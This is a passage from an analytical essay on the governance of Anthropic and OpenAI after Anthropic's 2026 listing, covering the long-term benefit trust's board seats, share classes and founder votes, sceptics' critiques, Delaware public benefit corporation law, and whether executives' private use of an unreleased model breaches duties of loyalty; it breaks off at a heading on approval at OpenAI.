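| The trust (four seats) | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix and lead independent director; Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; Vas Narasimhan; one vacancy |
| Stockholders generally, with the founders holding most of the votes after the listing (three seats) | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Daniela Amodei, president and chair of the board; Yasmin Razavi, partner at the investment firm Spark Capital |

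The wording of Anthropic's S-1 allows for such a gap. The trust's directors will make up a majority of the "authorized" members, meaning a majority of all seats, filled or empty. With one seat empty, the board has three directors elected by the trust and three others.

The charter in force in early October gave the chief executive an extra vote to break ties, unless he had a conflict of interest. Dario Amodei would presumably have had no extra vote on a motion to dismiss him. A tied motion would still have failed, so the trust's three directors would have needed support from Razavi or one of the Amodeis. The extra vote could have mattered more for less personal decisions, such as who may use an unreleased model. Dario Amodei might have been able to break an even split on that question if he had no evident private interest.

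The trustees can correct this themselves by filling the seat, and loops urged them to. Until they do, the argument that the trust controls the board depends partly on a power they haven't used.

The directors elected by the trust have an important role on safety. Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of whom is a founder, were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed to go public, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. If evidence of capability capture reached that committee from a worried employee or an internal audit, two directors elected by the trust would see it first. But the committee is part of the company's board, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the controlling nonprofit.

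### The share classes after the listing

Anthropic's S-1 for its public offering, filed on October 26, 2026, sets out five classes of common stock. The final prospectus in November kept the division of board seats between the trust and the founders.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and employees | One per share, for 49.9 percent of the general vote in total | Yes |
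| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the board | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | None |

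The "general vote" covers most matters that stockholders decide, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose, but it does not cover the trust's own seats. So the founders can win every general vote and still not elect a majority of the board. Popular AI warns against adding the general vote and the power to fill the trust's seats as if they were percentages of one vote.

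The members of the founders' company, Founder LLC, are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them must agree on how to vote the Class F share, so if all seven remain, the Amodei siblings need the support of at least two others. When no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 60 percent of Class A votes go against a proposal, 60 percent of the founders' votes also count against it, and the proposal fails.

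This deadlock rule gives some protection against a single rogue founder. If one founder misused a model and the others split over whether to support that person, the other stockholders could decide a general vote, though the founders could also vote their ordinary Class A shares, about 1.7 billion between them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities.

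Four of the founders could also use the Class F share against another founder, which would matter if that founder were also a director. The board can dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but he would probably keep his board seat unless stockholders voted to remove him, and the trust has no vote on that seat.

Outside investors have little chance of restraining the founders. Anthropic tells Class A buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes. Amazon held 14.6 percent of the stock after the offering and Google 13.4 percent, by Zinner's account, but their Class N shares carry no vote on general matters. Several investors also supply Anthropic with chips or computing power, and their contracts give them rights that their shares do not. Zinner adds that this is not evidence that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

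OpenAI's investors have a somewhat stronger position than Anthropic's, since holders of two-thirds of the votes can remove directors, though that threshold is hard to reach. Vonk concludes that Anthropic has deliberately removed stockholder oversight, leaving only oversight by governments. That conclusion omits the trust, whose usefulness depends on the people who run it.

### Anthropic's reasons for the founders' votes

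The founders had no extra votes before the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to give them supervoting shares to insulate them from outside stockholders. Dario Amodei owned only about 2 percent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Without special shares, he and his co-founders would have had a minority of the votes in a publicly traded company.

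Anthropic's stated reason is that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In a letter published with the prospectus, the founders reserve the option to move more slowly than they could if this makes their systems safer, even if competitors gain. They give the example of a model they initially kept from wide release because it could carry out cyber-attacks. Investors with a majority of the votes might have objected to the lost sales.

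Each founder has also pledged to donate 80 percent of their Anthropic equity. Giving away ordinary shares would reduce their votes, but the Class F share keeps its 50.1 percent of the vote however few other shares they own. This supports Anthropic's argument that control and personal profit need not go together. It also means that as the founders donate their shares, they will have less to lose from the company's decline but will keep the Class F share's voting power.

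These are reasons to trust the founders more than the stock market, but they give little indication of what would happen if a founder acted badly. As at OpenAI, delaying a release for safety could even extend a dishonest executive's head start.

Such voting arrangements are common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. At many of these companies the founders have enough votes to elect the entire board, while Anthropic's founders can elect only three of seven directors. Anthropic's board therefore has much more formal independence than the board of a typical technology company controlled by its founders.

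The founders have more control over board seats than they did before the listing. Back then, ordinary stockholders elected two directors, and investors with preferred stock elected a third, Razavi. The founders now decide all three seats through their share. If Razavi leaves or loses their confidence, her successor will need the founders' approval instead of the investors'.

### A contested removal, step by step

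The trust's power to remove directors has one important exception, for a "designated" seat among its four. If the trust nominates someone to this seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

Suppose that the trustees discover the secret use described earlier, and conclude that one director knew and kept quiet. They want the director gone, but the founders want the director to stay. The dispute would go as follows:

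1. The trustees check who elected the director. They can remove only someone in one of their own four seats. If the director is Razavi or one of the Amodeis, they cannot remove that person from the board, though their directors can still vote to change the management.
2. If the director holds one of the trust's three ordinary seats, the trustees remove and replace the director. The founders, the committee and the employees have no vote.
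3. If the director holds the designated seat, the trustees must decide whether to allege misconduct. If they do, the committee has no right to refuse. The director might go to court to dispute the allegation.
4. If the trustees remove the director without alleging misconduct, the committee can refuse and call an employee vote.
5. If the employees support the trust, the director leaves. The trustees then nominate a successor, whom the committee can also refuse, so there may be a second vote. If the employees support the committee, the director stays.

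The founders apparently cannot vote in step 4, because employees appear to cast these votes through Class E stock, which Anthropic issues to employees "excluding our co-founders". Executives who aren't co-founders seem to be eligible. Founders can still campaign among the staff, whose pay and promotion they influence.

A founder, Daniela Amodei, also takes part in the committee's decision as a member of the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust. Nasdaq normally requires nominating committees to be made up of independent directors, but it exempts "controlled companies", in which one party holds most of the power to elect the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and it has used the exemption to put Amodei on the committee.

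The trust freely chooses three of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide another three. If the board splits along those lines, the director in the designated seat has the deciding vote on whether to dismiss an executive. This probably explains Mowshowitz's view that the founders, together with the employees, can overrule the trust.

The founders' advantage is limited. The committee and the employees can keep a designated director in place or reject a nominee, but the trust makes the nominations, so the founders cannot put a friend in the seat unless the trustees choose that person. To use this power against the trust, the founders would need either a director the trustees had accepted who later sided with management, or a vacancy that produced a tie.

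The protection the rule would give executives also depends on what they did. If they used a model in secret, the trustees could accuse a director who knew and kept quiet of misconduct, which avoids the employee vote. That accusation would be hard to sustain if disinterested directors had approved the use under a paid licence. The trustees might then have to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct and persuade employees that an approved contract was wrong. Persuading employees would be harder still if the executives had used the model for political ends, because some employees might agree with them that the mission required it.

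There is a reasonable case for involving employees. Some may know much more than the trustees about who is using a model and for what. Executives still depend on staff, too. An employee vote gives engineers who object to a misuse of power a legal way to help remove a director, but only if the trustees act first.

OpenAI's experience suggests that employees could keep the trust from restraining Anthropic's founders. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and then backed down, largely because employees were loyal to him. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's structure appears to formalize this kind of employee power. Employees also own ordinary shares and could lose money if a dispute hurt the company. As insiders, some may also have taken part in the conduct that the trustees want to stop.

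### The trust's published and unpublished documents

Anthropic's charter is easier for outsiders to check than some of these other arrangements because it is public. Before the listing, researchers had to request copies from the state of Delaware, and Zach Stein-Perlman shared several online, as Willison (2026) recounts. Anthropic has since filed the charter with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where any stockholder or journalist can read it. The charter sets out how many directors each class of stock elects.

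These documents also show that the 2021 charter committed Anthropic to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", a phrase the company later replaced with "the long term benefit of humanity". Neither version of this purpose mentions the use of AI to gain private power. Trustees who wanted to remove a director over capability capture would have to argue that responsible development excludes it.

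Two other documents were not public when loops wrote in early October. One is the trust agreement, which governs how the trustees operate. The prospectus describes their terms and how they choose successors, but it may leave out exceptions. The agreement could also contain procedures for ending the trust, which critics cite when they call the trust powerless. The trust has no general duty to publish its documents.

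The second is a voting agreement, whose existence loops inferred from the charter. Under one clause, the trust's entry into the agreement does not count as a transfer of its Class T stock, which implies that the trust is a party to it. The agreement might be routine. Investors in private companies often sign one to settle who gets board seats, and such agreements usually end when the company goes public. But it could also bind the trustees to appoint certain directors, which would leave them less freedom than the charter suggests.

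Loops thought Anthropic might publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement as part of going public. Rijo counted 33 exhibits filed with the company's registration statement, but coverage of them has focused on financing and supply contracts. It is unclear whether the two agreements are among them.

Basic facts about the trust's decisions have sometimes been hard to establish. When Anthropic announced that Liddell had joined the board, it did not say that the trust had appointed him, and loops worked this out by eliminating the other seats. Loops argues that Anthropic should publish both agreements because the company's stated purpose gives the public an interest in knowing who governs its models.

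## The case that these structures leave insiders free

Sceptics make two separate arguments against the labs' structures. The first is that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust may have the legal power to remove insiders, but would have to back down because insiders control the staff, money and information that the company needs. The second is that insiders answer to fewer people than they would at an ordinary company, because investors have less power and the public has gained no right to take their place.

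A reader can accept one argument and reject the other. Someone who thinks Anthropic's trustees could easily get a founder dismissed might still object that the public cannot dismiss the trustees. Most of the critics worry about profit defeating the mission and seldom discuss executives who use a model for their own ends, so their arguments apply only partly to capability capture.

### Legal power and practical leverage

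OpenAI's recapitalization left the nonprofit formally in charge. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called this control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. He likened the nonprofit to a corporate foundation that serves the company's interests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025).

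OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, which partly contradicts Weissman. But the board soon backed down, and most of the directors who had removed Altman left, so the example supports Weissman's conclusion more than it refutes it. Zico Kolter's testimony that the Safety and Security Committee has obtained delays to models is better evidence against that conclusion. But since 2023, nobody has tested whether the Foundation can remove a chief executive who wants to stay.

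The Not For Private Gain coalition objects more narrowly to who exercises nonprofit control, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board. Its members evidently think such control is worth having, since they wrote letters asking the attorneys general to preserve it.

Obsolete also questioned whether enough of the PBC's eight directors were independent. One was Altman. Three others (Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi) ran businesses that were OpenAI customers or could gain from its commercial activity, according to research by two watchdog groups. Directors with such ties might hesitate to confront the executives, even if they own no OpenAI shares. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thinks the final deal is stronger than earlier proposals, but she told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard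 not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Executives also have better information than those who oversee them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal staff group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or a designated alternative, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's committee can intervene, but it depends on the company for much of what it knows.

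*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares the two labs with the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose history suggests how operational control can defeat a legal right. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, the parties gave most of the seats on the company's board to independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the company's social mission. Unilever kept control of the company's operations and finances.

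In 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The licensee needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew, but in 2022 Unilever gave it everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had said that these sales conflicted with the mission, and their decision ended up making the sales permanent. (Jesse Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes that the paper covers.)

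The executives of an AI lab have the kind of operational control that Unilever had over Ben & Jerry's. If trustees or Foundation directors objected to how executives were using a model, the executives could continue while the two sides argued. But unlike Ben & Jerry's directors, the labs' overseers can replace the board that hires the executives. The comparison therefore applies better to a dispute over one use of a model than to one over who runs the company.

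### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of public companies to abandon their social commitments "amoral drift". In their model, a bidder offers shareholders a high price for a company because it plans to make more money by causing some social harm. Each small shareholder may dislike the harm but sells anyway, knowing that one vote will not decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep their positions expect such bids and adopt the harmful strategy first.

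Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, was the first to apply this idea to AI companies. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, then revised it for private labs with few outside shareholders. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic "solved for the wrong variable" by protecting their boards from ordinary shareholders, when the greater threat came from employees and technology suppliers with a stake in future profits. The chapter calls them superstakeholders. They want the profits as much as any shareholder, and they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their work or computing power.

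OpenAI in 2023 had both kinds. A sale of employees' shares in early 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so staff had a lot to lose from a crisis. They could also leave easily, because Microsoft offered them all jobs. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had said that losing access to its servers would effectively paralyze the company's work. The chapter suggests that the nonprofit's board may have misjudged how much power these groups had, but describes this account as speculative.

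Superstakeholders might not protect an executive who was taking capabilities for private ends. They care about the value of their stakes, and an executive who secretly runs a model for a private firm uses the company's computing time and risks a scandal. Employees would have a financial reason to want the practice stopped, and a reason to defend the executive only if they thought losing this person would cost them more. That is plausible for a celebrated founder but much less so for a vice president.

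Staff and suppliers might be more tolerant of political use. If executives used a model to draft legislation that strengthened their own position and weakened the company's competitors, staff and suppliers could profit and would have little financial reason to object.

The chapter suggests paying employees partly in shares that depend on safety targets. It concludes that an outside body resembling Anthropic's trust would be the most trustworthy judge of whether the company had met those targets. Even these critics therefore see a use for independent overseers, though the overseers would influence insiders through their pay rather than the threat of dismissal.

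### The 2024 argument about Anthropic's trust

AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2024 that Anthropic's trust might have no real power. Anthropic had disclosed that a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust, but had not published the rules or said how large the majority had to be. AI Lab Watch pointed out that stockholders might never need to use this power, because the threat alone could deter trustees from doing anything stockholders disliked. It also inferred from Anthropic's silence that the details would look bad.

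Some of this is now out of date. The trust has the right to elect four of seven directors, so it has much more power over the board than in 2024. loops examined the charter in force in early October 2026 and found no clause that let other stockholders override the trust. Turning the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. Any power to dissolve the trust must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished.

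Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026, believed that such a power existed and called it a "kill switch". They see it as an advantage because it gives investors a way out if the trustees do serious damage. AI Lab Watch saw it as a defect. Fortune (2026) reported that Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's but don't think it resolves the conflict between investors and the mission.

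Both assessments assume that investors would use the power. But the founders now have 50.1 percent of the general vote, and it is unclear whether the trust agreement counts votes the same way. If it does, investors could not dissolve the trust without the founders' agreement. That would weaken AI Lab Watch's original concern about investors, but it would give trustees a reason to worry about displeasing the founders, who are among the people they are supposed to restrain.

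### How much leverage insiders would have

The best reply to the leverage argument is that insiders' leverage depends on what they have done. In 2023 OpenAI's board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid", and most employees sided with him. If a board could show staff that an executive had been running an unreleased model for a private fund, fewer of them might threaten to resign. The executive would also find it harder to appeal to investors, whose property the fund was using. No one has tested this at either lab, but it is a reason not to assume that every later dispute will end as the 2023 one did.

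Legal powers can also change how a dispute ends when neither side wants to go to court. OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control of its business after the attorneys general intervened. OpenAI also had considerable leverage. Obsolete notes that executives had suggested to the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if the state blocked its plans, although Altman later said he had promised Rob Bonta not to threaten this. Obsolete argues that the outcome was more political than legal and that OpenAI got most of what it wanted. Still, the company accepted conditions that it would probably not have chosen.

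The labs' dependence on outside money has also changed since the Harvard chapter. By Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's S-1, the company had raised $141 billion before its listing and still had $131 billion of it. With that much cash, it is less vulnerable to investors who threaten to withhold funding. But Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so its suppliers still have influence over it. OpenAI depends less on Microsoft than it did in 2023 because it now has agreements with other suppliers. However, it had about $1.4 trillion in financial obligations at the time of the recapitalization and needs a great deal of new money to meet them.

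Supporters can point to other companies that foundations own or control, which are more common in Europe. Research cited in the Harvard chapter finds that these companies do relatively well commercially, and that keeping foundation directors separate from managers helps prevent the managers' interests from taking over. By that standard, Anthropic's trustees are better placed than the OpenAI Foundation's directors, most of whom also oversee the business. But the same research finds that such companies do best when the foundation's directors feel like owners, and according to the chapter, trustees with one-year terms are unlikely to feel that way.

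Fried and Reiter question how much these examples prove. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have mission-driven owners but no outside investors. Hershey and Novo Nordisk have outside investors, but the missions of the bodies that control them rarely conflict with profit. Fried and Reiter found only three companies where self-appointed guardians of a mission could override investors with sharply different interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three cases are too few for supporters or sceptics to say with much confidence how such a conflict usually ends.

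### What Delaware's PBC statute requires

The accountability argument starts with Delaware's PBC statute, which governs both businesses. Section 362 requires them to balance the interests of stockholders, the people they affect and the stated public benefit. That benefit can be a reduction in harm, but it must go to someone other than the stockholders.

The statute does not rank these interests or set a minimum for any of them. A board that heavily favors stockholders and a board that favors the public might both be acting lawfully. This flexibility helps a company that wants to delay a profitable product for safety reasons, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to show that a board struck the wrong balance.

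Section 365 requires directors to do this balancing but limits their liability for it. The safe harbour described earlier protects informed and disinterested decisions. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest about the balance. If a director has no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, so a director who balances badly will usually owe nothing.

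An executive who runs a model for a private investment firm could not easily use this protection. It covers directors' decisions about how to balance interests, not private use of company property. A director who shared in the gains would not be disinterested. The safe harbour would be more useful to disinterested directors who approved the arrangement in return for a fee to the company, as in the licensed use described earlier.

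The statute requires little reporting. Under section 366, the statement that a PBC owes its stockholders at least every two years must contain:

- the objectives that the board has set;
- the standards it has adopted to measure progress;
- factual information, based on those standards, about whether the company met the objectives;
- an assessment of its success.

The board chooses the objectives and the standards, and the statute does not require an outsider to check the results. A lab could comply without saying who had used its models before release, or for what. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little. OpenAI's agreement with California improves on the statute by requiring an annual public report. Anthropic, as a listed company, must disclose significant dealings with its directors and executives. Those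 disclosures would probably reveal a paid licence to a founder's firm but not secret use of its models.

### Duties without anyone to enforce them

Legal scholars have long doubted that such duties change how directors behave. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarizes two of their objections. First, the people whose interests directors must consider have no right to sue, and courts defer heavily to directors when stockholders sue, so directors can neglect the public at little risk. Second, the PBC form may be nearly redundant. Courts already defer to the informed decisions of directors of ordinary corporations who have no conflict of interest, so those directors already have considerable room to consider the public.

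Tallarita explains the problem more generally, using the work of Wesley Hohfeld, an early 20th-century legal philosopher. For Hohfeld, one person has a duty only if another has a matching right. Someone whom the law merely permits to act has a privilege. In an interview with Siegenthaler (2026), in *Faculty Features*, Tallarita argues that many proposals to make companies serve society give managers more privileges while appearing to give them duties. The proposals work only if managers are benevolent, but "we don't simply trust the goodwill and benevolence of people" when designing laws.

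His argument in the interview is general, but it would apply to Anthropic. The company's directors must weigh the public's interests, though no member of the public has a right to make them do so. If a founder used a model to influence an election, the directors would have to consider the interests of the people whose votes it affected, but those people could not enforce that duty.

In November 2026, shortly after Anthropic's S-1 became public, Tallarita and the law scholar Kevin Frazier discussed the company's PBC status, trustees and classes of stock in a podcast episode, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier 2026). They asked what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. That is the usual framing, but a founder who wants political power and has no interest in raising profits presents a different problem.

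Anthropic added the trust to address a PBC's lack of accountability. But Fried and Reiter describe overseers of this kind as "agents without principals". An agent acts on behalf of a principal, who can usually replace an agent who performs badly. Humanity cannot replace Anthropic's trustees or the Foundation's directors. A company also cannot easily pay them for success, because there is no agreed measure of how much humanity has benefited. These overseers may therefore do too little, or act rashly and damage the mission.

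The limits on who can sue the trustees make them more likely to do too little. Anthropic and its stockholders can enforce the trust. The Harvard chapter points out that stockholders might sue trustees who harmed the company, but would presumably not sue trustees who allowed something dangerous and profitable. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped to select the first trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah is the only one of those first five trustees who remains.

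### What investors have lost and overseers have gained

Supporters can use the claim that the PBC form is redundant to answer the accountability argument. If directors of ordinary companies already have nearly as much discretion as directors of PBCs, the PBC form cannot have freed insiders from much. Directors and officers of a PBC still owe duties of loyalty to the company, and they have no more right than anyone else to take its property.

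The labs' full structures also do better on Tallarita's test than the PBC form alone. OpenAI's Foundation has a duty to its mission, which the attorneys general have a right to enforce. The phrase "agents without principals" therefore overstates the freedom of the Foundation's directors, who answer to elected officials, even if those officials have other priorities. Anthropic has no equivalent. Its trust has the power, in Hohfeld's sense, to unseat the directors it elects, but nobody outside the company and its stockholders can make the trustees use it.

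If the test is who can enforce the mission, the accountability argument is strong against a PBC with no independent overseer, weaker against Anthropic, and weaker still against OpenAI. If the test is independence, the argument is stronger against OpenAI than against Anthropic, because Anthropic's trust is more separate from the people it oversees than the OpenAI Foundation is.

### Restraining investors and restraining founders

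The people who designed these structures were mainly trying to protect a mission from investors. Protecting the public from founders is a different task, and the same provision can help with one and do nothing for the other, or even make it harder:

| Provision | Effect on investors | Effect on founders and executives |
|---|---|---|
| PBC directors' duty to balance interests | Cannot insist that profit come first | More discretion for those who are directors |
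| OpenAI's mission-only rule | Directors must ignore their profits on safety and security | Directors must also ignore executives' private interests |
| Foundation's power to appoint OpenAI's directors | Cannot choose the board | Can lose their positions, if the Foundation will act against colleagues |
| Trust's four seats on Anthropic's board | Cannot elect a majority | Can lose their management jobs if those four directors agree |
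| Founders' 50.1 percent of Anthropic's general vote | Cannot win a vote that the founders oppose as a group | Become harder to remove from the board |

In an ordinary company, investors would help restrain insiders. They would have good reason to vote out directors who let an executive use the company's best model for a private fund, since the fund's gains would come partly at the investors' expense. Both labs have given up some of this protection by making investors weaker. The loss is probably smaller where insiders use a model for political ends, which might not reduce profits at all. It is also limited because investors cannot vote against a use they have never heard of.

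Whether the public is better off depends on who received the power that investors lost. At Anthropic, the trust, which is separate from management, got four board seats, and the founders got a deciding vote over the other three. The trust's seats protect the mission from investors and also help protect the public from the founders, but the founders' votes protect the mission only as long as the founders remain faithful to it. At OpenAI, the Foundation got the power to appoint the company's whole board, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on that board.

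Anthropic also wants to keep its AI out of the hands of hostile outsiders. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, once most of the founders have left and their special share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. Companies once commonly used this structure to stop hostile takeovers. It would slow down an outsider trying to seize the company and its models, but also stockholders trying to replace directors for protecting a dishonest chief executive.

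The mission itself can be useful to insiders. A founder can claim to be serving it, as in the political use described earlier, while an investor who wants more profit has to argue against it. Rules that keep investors from interfering with the mission would make it harder for them to object. The trustees could still object, but they would have to disagree with the founders about what the mission requires, which is harder than showing that someone put profit ahead of it.

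Protection from investors therefore helps against founders when it gives power to people who are independent of the founders, know what they are doing and are willing to act. Supporters think that the labs' structures come close enough to this, and sceptics think that they don't. They disagree on four questions:

- What counts as a breach? Supporters expect duties of loyalty and the mission to rule out private use of a model. Sceptics think insiders could get approval for it, or present it as part of the mission.
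- Who can sue? Supporters rely on the attorneys general at OpenAI and on stockholders at Anthropic. Sceptics reply that the public cannot sue, and that those who can may not want to.
- Would overseers find out and act in time? Supporters point to the power to remove directors and halt releases. Sceptics point to November 2023, and to how much overseers depend on executives for information.
- Can insiders change the rules? Supporters cite the consents and notices that a change would need. Sceptics note that insiders hold some of the votes, and that important documents remain unpublished.

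## Whether private use of an AI capability breaks a legal duty

Delaware law forbids directors and officers of Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC to use company property for themselves without permission. OpenAI's insiders are also subject to charity rules, because a nonprofit controls the business. Neither set of rules specifically covers AI capabilities, so to find a breach, a court would have to treat exclusive access to a model as property, a business opportunity or an economic benefit.

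Executives who secretly ran an unreleased model for their own investment firm would almost certainly breach a legal duty at either lab. If they disclosed their interest and paid for a licence, whether they breached a duty would depend on who approved the licence and at what price. Political use is the hardest to judge, because the executives could say they were doing the company's work.

### Loyalty and corporate opportunities

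The duty of loyalty requires directors and officers to put the company's interests before their own. They may not use its money, staff, equipment or confidential information for private purposes. Other employees owe a narrower duty as the company's agents, and their contracts usually limit how they may use its systems.

The duty of loyalty also covers business opportunities. In the leading case, *Guth v. Loft* (1939), Charles Guth, the president of the candy company Loft, acquired Pepsi-Cola for himself and built it up with Loft's money, facilities and employees. The Delaware courts made him hand over his Pepsi shares to Loft.

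The Delaware Supreme Court's *Broz v. Cellular Info. Systems, Inc* (1996) restates the test from that case. A director or officer may not take an opportunity if:

- the company can afford to pursue it;
- it falls within the company's line of business;
- the company has an interest in it or a reasonable expectation of getting it;
- taking it would bring the person into conflict with their duties to the company.

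No single factor decides a case. Robert Broz, a director of a cellular telephone company, bought a licence to serve part of northern Michigan for another company that he owned. A lower court held that he should first have offered it formally to the board, but the Supreme Court disagreed. A broker had approached Broz privately, the telephone company had recently left bankruptcy and could not afford the licence, and its chief executive had told him the company was not interested. A formal offer would have protected Broz from a later lawsuit, but he had no duty to make one.

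Executives who used a lab's model to trade could use part of Broz's argument. Neither lab is an investment firm, and a court considers the company's position when the opportunity arose, not what it might do later. The lab could reply that the court in *Guth* defined a line of business broadly, to include activities that suit the company's needs and that it has the knowledge, experience and ability to pursue. That definition could cover almost any activity for a company that sells general-purpose AI.

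The executives' use of the model is a much bigger problem for them. Under *Guth*, directors and officers may take an outside opportunity only if, among other conditions, they have not wrongfully used the company's resources to pursue it. Broz used nothing that belonged to the telephone company, but the executives' whole advantage would come from the lab's model and computers.

### Secret use

Secret use would therefore be a breach even if the lab had no interest in trading. The lab would have lost computing time and the chance to charge for early access. The executives' best defence might be a company policy that lets staff try unreleased models. A court might accept that defence from an engineer who used a model to plan a holiday, but it would be unlikely to treat the policy as permission to run an investment firm.

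At Anthropic, the claim would rest on company law and the executives' contracts. OpenAI's executives would owe the same duties to the PBC, and some of them could also owe federal tax on benefits taken from a charity.

The closest case so far has produced no ruling on whether such conduct is disloyal. Tesla shareholders accused Elon Musk of redirecting Tesla's money and staff to his other companies, including the AI company xAI, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Scores Major Win as Delaware Court Tosses Massive Tesla Lawsuits* (2026). Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the lawsuits in April 2026 because a Tesla bylaw requires such claims to be filed in a Texas court. The shareholders appealed the next month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026).

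### Licensed use and Delaware's 2025 amendments

Licensed use gives the executives a much better defence, because they disclose their interest and directors without a stake approve the deal. Delaware strengthened that defence in March 2025 by amending section 144 of its corporation law.

Under the old section, approval by disinterested directors meant that a contract was not void or voidable merely because of the conflict of interest. Courts could still examine whether the people involved had been loyal. The amended section replaces that rule with a bar on remedies against them, as Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025) explains. A court can no longer award damages or equitable relief (orders such as an injunction or the return of property) against a director or officer because of the conflict, if the deal meets any one of three conditions in the Delaware General Assembly's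 *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025):

- **Approval by directors.** Everyone on the board or committee knows the material facts about the deal and the insider's interest in it. A majority of the disinterested directors then approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has an interest, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must decide.
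- **Approval by stockholders.** Disinterested stockholders approve the deal by a majority of the votes they cast, with full information and without coercion.
- **Fairness.** The deal is fair to the company and its stockholders.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to get approval for deals with controlling stockholders from an informed committee of disinterested directors, from disinterested stockholders, or from both. According to Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Section 144 Safe Harbor Amendments*, the amendments also apply to older deals, unless someone had sued or made a formal demand before February 17, 2025.

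In *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144*, Klehr Harrison expects courts to dismiss most challenges to qualifying deals at the pleading stage. Plaintiffs normally cannot demand a defendant's internal documents until they get past that stage, so in a dispute over a model licence, they might never find out what the executives' firm had done with the model.

The executives would still have to be candid with the directors to get this protection. They might know much more than the directors about what an unreleased model can do, and its abilities are surely a material fact about a licence to use it. If the model could predict markets and the executives described it as a research tool, the directors' approval would not protect them. A licence for trading also would not excuse them if they used the model for something else.

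#### Approval at Anthropic

Anthropic's stock market listing makes approval easier to defend. If the board has found that a director meets Nasdaq's independence standards, a court will presume that the director is disinterested in a deal to which he or she is not a party. To rebut this presumption, a plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship, and long service alongside a founder would probably not be enough.

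The founders' voting power could make the process stricter. Section 144 has separate conditions for deals that benefit a controlling stockholder, and these apply to a person or group with most of the votes in general elections of directors. The founders' company has 50.1 percent of Anthropic's general vote, although that vote fills only three of the seven board seats. If a court treated the founders as a controlling group, directors could protect a licence to the founders' investment firm through approval by a committee with the power to negotiate and reject the deal, a vote of disinterested stockholders, or proof that the deal was fair. A licence to a single founder's firm might need only ordinary approval.

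#### Approval at OpenAI

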